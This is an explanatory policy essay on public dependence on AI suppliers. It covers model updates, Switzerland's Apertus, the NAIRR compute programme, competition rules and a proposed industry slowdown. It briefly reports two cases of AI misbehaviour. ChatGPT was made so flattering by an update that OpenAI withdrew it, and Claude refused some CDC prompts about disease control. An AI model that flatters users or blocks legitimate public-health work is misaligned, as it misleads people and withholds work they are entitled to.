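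The supplier may also change the model. Carahsoft advertised Anthropic's offer as including "continuous updates", which are attractive but may alter something an office relies on. If officials use a model to pick out the most urgent of 10,000 complaints, a new version may pick different ones, and nobody may notice. That such changes would harm a federal agency's work is conjecture, but ordinary users have seen a model change suddenly. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

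The Defense Department was better protected because it and its cloud suppliers tested every new version of Claude before use, and installed versions did not change. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version in 2025, and Claude refused some of its prompts, perhaps because questions about controlling a disease can resemble questions about spreading one. The agency had to ask Anthropic for help, and the company worked with it to fix the problem.

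At worst, an agency makes decisions that citizens can't appeal because no official can explain them. This has happened with much simpler software. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Some people lost many hours a week, and the nurses who visited them could not say why. A lawsuit revealed errors in the software, including in how it handled cerebral palsy, and in 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using it.

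Experts could at least check that algorithm line by line. If an official asks a language model why it recommended refusing a claim, the model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Whether federal agencies will let models decide claims in this way is conjecture. HHS and Anthropic mostly describe using them for drafting, analysis and programming, and an official can still take responsibility for the result. The danger grows if the official has to approve more drafts than they can check carefully.

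### Britain's Humphrey

The British government does more of this work itself. Its Incubator for AI, a team of technical specialists in the civil service, builds a set of tools called Humphrey, including one that sorts responses to public consultations by theme and another that writes up meetings. The *Guardian* reported in June 2025 that the tools ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The government paid for these models by use through its existing cloud contracts, so it could replace a model without making officials learn a new tool, and it employed people who could test the replacement. That makes Britain less dependent on any one of the three companies than HHS is on Anthropic. But all three are American, so Britain, like Estonia, would need an open-weight model in reserve in case the US government ordered them to stop supplying it.

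## Public AI and rules for private suppliers

A government that fears losing access to American models can download an open-weight one, but it then depends on another company to publish the next version. Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, as an example of public AI, meaning models or compute that public bodies own, fund or govern for general use. The United States has instead pooled compute for its researchers. Governments can also leave AI to private suppliers and pass laws that limit how those suppliers treat their customers.

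### How Switzerland built Apertus

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Apertus* how they trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. The training text contained 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English.

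By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for every token. For the larger model that gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

The team's own estimate is slightly higher, at 6.74 × 10²⁴. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. The team thinks it could now repeat the run in about 90 days, using roughly 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

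At a commercial rent of $3 per chip-hour, the main run would have cost about $18 million, excluding salaries, experiments and failed attempts. That is about a seventh of the estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra two years earlier, and less than 1% of what Anthropic's Dario Amodei had projected for a frontier run by 2025 or 2026. Part of the Swiss public's contribution was computer time. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind the model, began in December 2023 with more than 10 million chip-hours on Alps. It also has a grant of 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. That is about 55 centimes a year for each Swiss resident.

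The team was unusually strict about data. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. The team respected these requests as they stood in January 2025 and removed pages that crawlers had collected before the owners objected. To stop the model from memorising texts word for word, the team left some tokens of each passage out of the training score. This worked even for passages that the model saw 128 times.

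The Apertus team published the model's weights, training code and intermediate versions, and the scripts for rebuilding its dataset. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. Apertus shares the highest score, 89 out of 100, on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*.

### How good it is

At its release, Apertus performed much worse than open-weight models of the same size from Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen), and it also did worse on questions about Switzerland. The table gives percentage scores from Hernández-Cano and colleagues' own tests.

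| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

The usual explanation, which is probably partly right, is that a developer who respects copyright and publishes everything has less good data to use. But OLMo 2, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is also fully open and beat Apertus in general knowledge and mathematics with less than half the parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models, unlike Apertus, had gone through an extra stage of training on problems with checkable answers. Adding that stage to a later version could close some of the gap.

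Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. The larger model had trained on another 2 trillion tokens and could now interpret images and reason before answering. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares it with a current commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, runs a chatbot that answers questions about the city from official documents. In the weeks after the upgrade, automatic scoring rated 59% of Apertus 1.5's answers as good, against 87% for Luna. One person then put the same 20 questions to both models. Luna gave the better answer to six and Apertus to two, and they tied on the other 12.

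Liip compared two complete systems, not just the models. Apertus tokens cost Liip about four times as much as Luna tokens, so Liip gave Apertus half as much source text to keep the cost per question similar. The two systems also used different search software. When the tester asked for the mayor's name, Apertus replied that its documents did not contain it, because the search had not found the right page. The first version had named the previous mayor. The price difference may be harder to remove. Apertus uses all 70 billion parameters for every token, while many newer models use only a fraction of theirs, and its hosts have far fewer customers than OpenAI to share the cost of the machines.

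Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with Apertus, estimated in a Swissinfo article that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Even if version 1.5 has halved that lag, it is still about a year behind, roughly three times the four-month lag of the best open-weight models.

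### Who uses it

People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year. Many downloads are never used, but Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community, told Ibrahim he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derived models. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) links to an online version that anyone can try without logging in.

The best example of public use is in the canton of Ticino, which translates administrative documents with an adapted version of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, built by Artificialy according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and no longer has to send them to a commercial provider for translation. CSCS (2026) reports that Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs the model on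 its own machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position. In Singapore, a public programme adapted Apertus to Southeast Asian languages, partly because its researchers needed to know exactly what data the model had been trained on. Liip, however, had not used Apertus in any client project by September 2026.

By running its own copy, Ticino has taken back most of the supplier's control over its translations. This is good evidence that a public body can become independent for a narrow, routine task, but it doesn't show that a public developer could keep up with the frontier. Alps has a little over 10,000 of these chips, so it can supply about 90 million chip-hours a year if it does nothing else. A training run a hundred times the size of Apertus's would occupy the whole machine for almost seven years and cost about $1.8 billion at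 the same rental rate.

Apertus also depends on Nvidia, and therefore on American export policy. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to Switzerland and most other countries. The next administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

### Compute for American researchers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, started the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers and teachers apply for time on computers owned by federal agencies, universities and companies. About 900 teams and educators used it in its first two and a half years, according to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*. That figure excludes unsuccessful applicants, so it doesn't measure how much demand the pilot turned away.

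Granted AI puts NAIRR's total capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion calculations a second. An H100 chip does about a million billion a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. If NAIRR's figure uses the same precision, its capacity equals about 3,800 H100s, or four for each team. OpenAI could use about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, roughly 460 times as many. But supercomputing centres often quote speeds at 64-bit precision, at which an H100 is about 15 times slower. If NAIRR's figure is for 64-bit precision, its capacity equals about 56,000 H100s, and OpenAI had about 31 times as many.

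Companies donate some of NAIRR's capacity. At the launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and support and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, and more than 25 private organisations have since taken part. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* presents this as a strength, because researchers can use the companies' best tools and turn discoveries into products sooner. But donors can choose whom they help and whether to renew their support. Anthropic's first contribution was access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change. The company chose that subject, so scientists with equally good projects in other fields had to look elsewhere.

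In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre for NAIRR (Bruch, 2026). The Texas Advanced Computing Center is the other lead institution. The new centre will coordinate the organisations that provide computing and run a national portal, according to NSF. Because the award lasts only five years, Granted AI overstates its effect in saying that it makes NAIRR permanent. The centre can't use the money to buy computers or pay for research, as Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* explains, so it can share out existing capacity better but can't add to it.

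In 2023, a federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The operations centre will get $7 million a year. Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, said in May that AI agents would be "transformational" for scientific discovery, according to Government Executive (2026). If NSF could spend the centre's whole budget on agents, it could give 12 scientists as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher uses.

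### Rules for private suppliers

Public AI on this scale will not replace the large suppliers, so most proposals are meant to limit what those suppliers can do. The table lists the main proposals.

| Rule | Levers it limits | Does it exist in law? |
|---|---|---|
| Easier switching | Price, continuity, data | Yes, in the EU for cloud services |
| Conditions in public contracts | Behaviour, continuity, data | Yes, for US federal agencies; elsewhere often contract by contract |
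| Equal treatment of customers | Price, admission, behaviour | In the EU for some large platforms; only proposed for AI models |
| Separating models from applications | Price, admission, behaviour | Only proposed for AI |
| Merger control | All five, by keeping rivals in business | Yes, in most large economies |

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers of a cloud service leave at two months' notice and take their data with them. It bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. In the earlier example from Besanson's model, if a law cut the cost of moving from $4 million to $1 million, the supplier could push the developer's profit no lower than $9 million, instead of $6 million. However, the Data Act can't make a new model respond to a clinic's existing instructions in the same way as the old one, and for Penda's clinics in Nairobi that would be the main cost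 of switching.

Public buyers can protect themselves through their contracts, as Estonia did when it barred OpenAI from training on pupils' conversations. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to include terms that prevent lock-in and bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The health department still planned a contract with Anthropic without open competition, so that the department could keep what it already had. Such terms help only if an agency is prepared to leave a supplier that breaks them or raises its price.

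Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar the owners of AI models from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service, so that they can't slow down a competitor's product while favouring their own. The EU's Digital Markets Act already has similar rules for some services of the largest platforms, including a ban on ranking their own products above a rival's without good reason. The Act's list of covered services includes cloud computing and virtual assistants but does not name general-purpose AI models. A regulator could test for discrimination by sending identical requests through the supplier's own application and a competitor's account, then comparing the speed and quality of the answers. Discrimination in quality would be harder to detect if the supplier used a slightly different model for its own application.

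Separation would go further by forbidding the owner of a model to sell applications that compete with its customers. The American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed separating layers of the AI industry in this way. In Besanson's condition, a supplier with no application of its own has a margin m of zero, which makes the left side of the inequality zero, so the supplier never gains by giving developers worse service. A US law of 1906 set a precedent by barring railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. In AI, separation could have serious drawbacks. A strict rule would force OpenAI to sell off its main product, ChatGPT, because it is an application, and customers might then pay two profit margins where they now pay one.

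Competition authorities in most large economies can block mergers, but AI companies have found ways to combine without formally merging. In September 2024, the British authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of staff from the start-up Inflection and licensing of its technology counted as a merger, but cleared the deal because it saw no serious harm to competition. Merger control also does not limit growth that comes from winning customers, which is mainly how a company like Anthropic grows.

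### Objections and replies

A public model can be worth funding even if it is a year or two behind and better ones are free to download. CSCS quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, as saying that the model is not meant to compete with companies' frontier models. It has to be good enough for jobs like Ticino's and give public buyers an alternative when they negotiate. Variety is also useful in itself. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that more developers would prevent a "digital monoculture" and make the United States more resilient to shocks.

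A downloaded model from Mistral or Moonshot would serve those purposes too, and would usually be more capable. So the case for training a model with public money has to rest on what companies don't provide: training data that anyone can inspect, attention to small languages such as Romansh, and people who know how to build a model if companies stop publishing theirs. A government that mainly wants a reserve would do better to buy computers and run the best open-weight models on them. Switzerland is doing some of both. CSCS has opened a service that gives Swiss academics access to several language models, including Apertus.

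Public ownership also gives power to whoever governs. In the spring of 2025 NSF cancelled more than 1,000 research grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation, because they no longer fitted its priorities. Courts later ordered the government to restore some of them. The same agency decides who gets time on NAIRR. Governments can reduce this risk by letting independent panels decide who gets grants and computing time, and by publishing the weights of public models. If the Swiss authorities ended funding for Apertus in 2028 or disliked its answers, they could stop the next version but could not recall the copies in Ticino and Singapore.

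Rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. If compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, a start-up with $10 million in annual revenue would spend half of it on compliance. Anthropic, with annualized revenue of $30 billion in March 2026, would spend less than 0.02%. AI Frontiers, a newsletter on AI policy, accepts that differing state laws burden start-ups more, and points to New York's solution, which is to apply its proposals only to the largest frontier models.

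The EU's AI Act similarly imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Apertus used about two thirds of that, so the duties don't apply to it, but they would apply to a successor that used one and a half times as much computing. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will affect smaller and smaller developers unless lawmakers raise it. A duty to treat customers equally is less likely to entrench the leading companies, because lawmakers can limit it to companies that have a large market share and compete with their own customers.

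The safety objection is harder to answer, because a supplier that must serve everyone must also serve attackers. Cotra's proposal to make companies sell their internal models has the same problem. Ramzanali and Wheeler's wording covers only "unjust" discrimination, so a company could still refuse a customer who is trying to break into a hospital. It could also keep checking identities before selling its strongest cybersecurity tools. But it might then decide that its competitors are too risky to serve. To prevent this, the law could require companies to publish their criteria for refusing customers and let rejected customers appeal to someone outside the company. Public models add little danger for now, since an attacker can download stronger ones.

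### A slowdown agreed by competitors

Some people inside the AI companies want much stronger measures. OpenAI researchers were among those who signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that the companies must coordinate to slow the race.

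The prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline is a situation in which two parties would both gain if both held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the other does. If either Anthropic or OpenAI alone spent six more months on safety tests, the other could take its customers. Both might prefer that both waited, but neither will wait without some assurance about the other. An agreement would provide that assurance, but antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back better products.

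In September 2026, NPR reported critics' argument that safety coordination among the leading companies would consolidate those companies' power. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause* reports similar doubts about the proposed pause. Francesco Bianchi, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, found it convenient for a market leader to ask for a freeze. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics argued that frontier companies worry about open weights because open weights threaten their profits, and that a ban on them would lead to a system in which only "trusted developers" could operate.

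Whether the critics are right depends on which companies a slowdown would cover. If only the three leading companies paused, Moonshot and Mistral would have time to catch up, and concentration would fall. If the pause also stopped the companies behind them, or came with a ban on open weights, it would preserve the leaders' position. Gao's fear could be sincere and well founded in either case. A company's commercial interest in a pause is therefore a reason to examine the pause's terms, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

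On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). If the companies did agree, customers could pay the same subscription for products that improve more slowly. But the subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and American courts do not usually infer one just because competitors say or do similar things.

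The companies' leaders had answered the antitrust question differently. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. These positions are compatible if Altman meant work such as sharing test methods, which competitors in many industries do legally, and Amodei wanted to discuss when to release models. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A pause ordered by law would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would not have to agree among themselves. Legislators could also decide whether the pause should cover smaller developers.

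### Reforming institutions instead

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think much of the debate gives too much weight to the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They regard AI as transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do, partly because of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

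If they are right, a health ministry with a limited budget should probably hire people who can test and replace models before it spends money on training one. Penda's experience coaching its staff supports this, as do Liip's tests in Zurich, where better search software would have corrected some of Apertus's mistakes. Slow adoption would also give governments more time to write rules before hospitals and schools depend on a supplier.

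Their argument is weaker where a supplier or a government decides who may use a model at all. Better organisation at the European Union's cybersecurity agency would not have lifted the American order on Mythos 5 in June. Institutional reform may also need some public AI. Ticino's officials could insist on keeping migrants' papers in the building because they had a model they could run there and a local company that knew how to adapt it.
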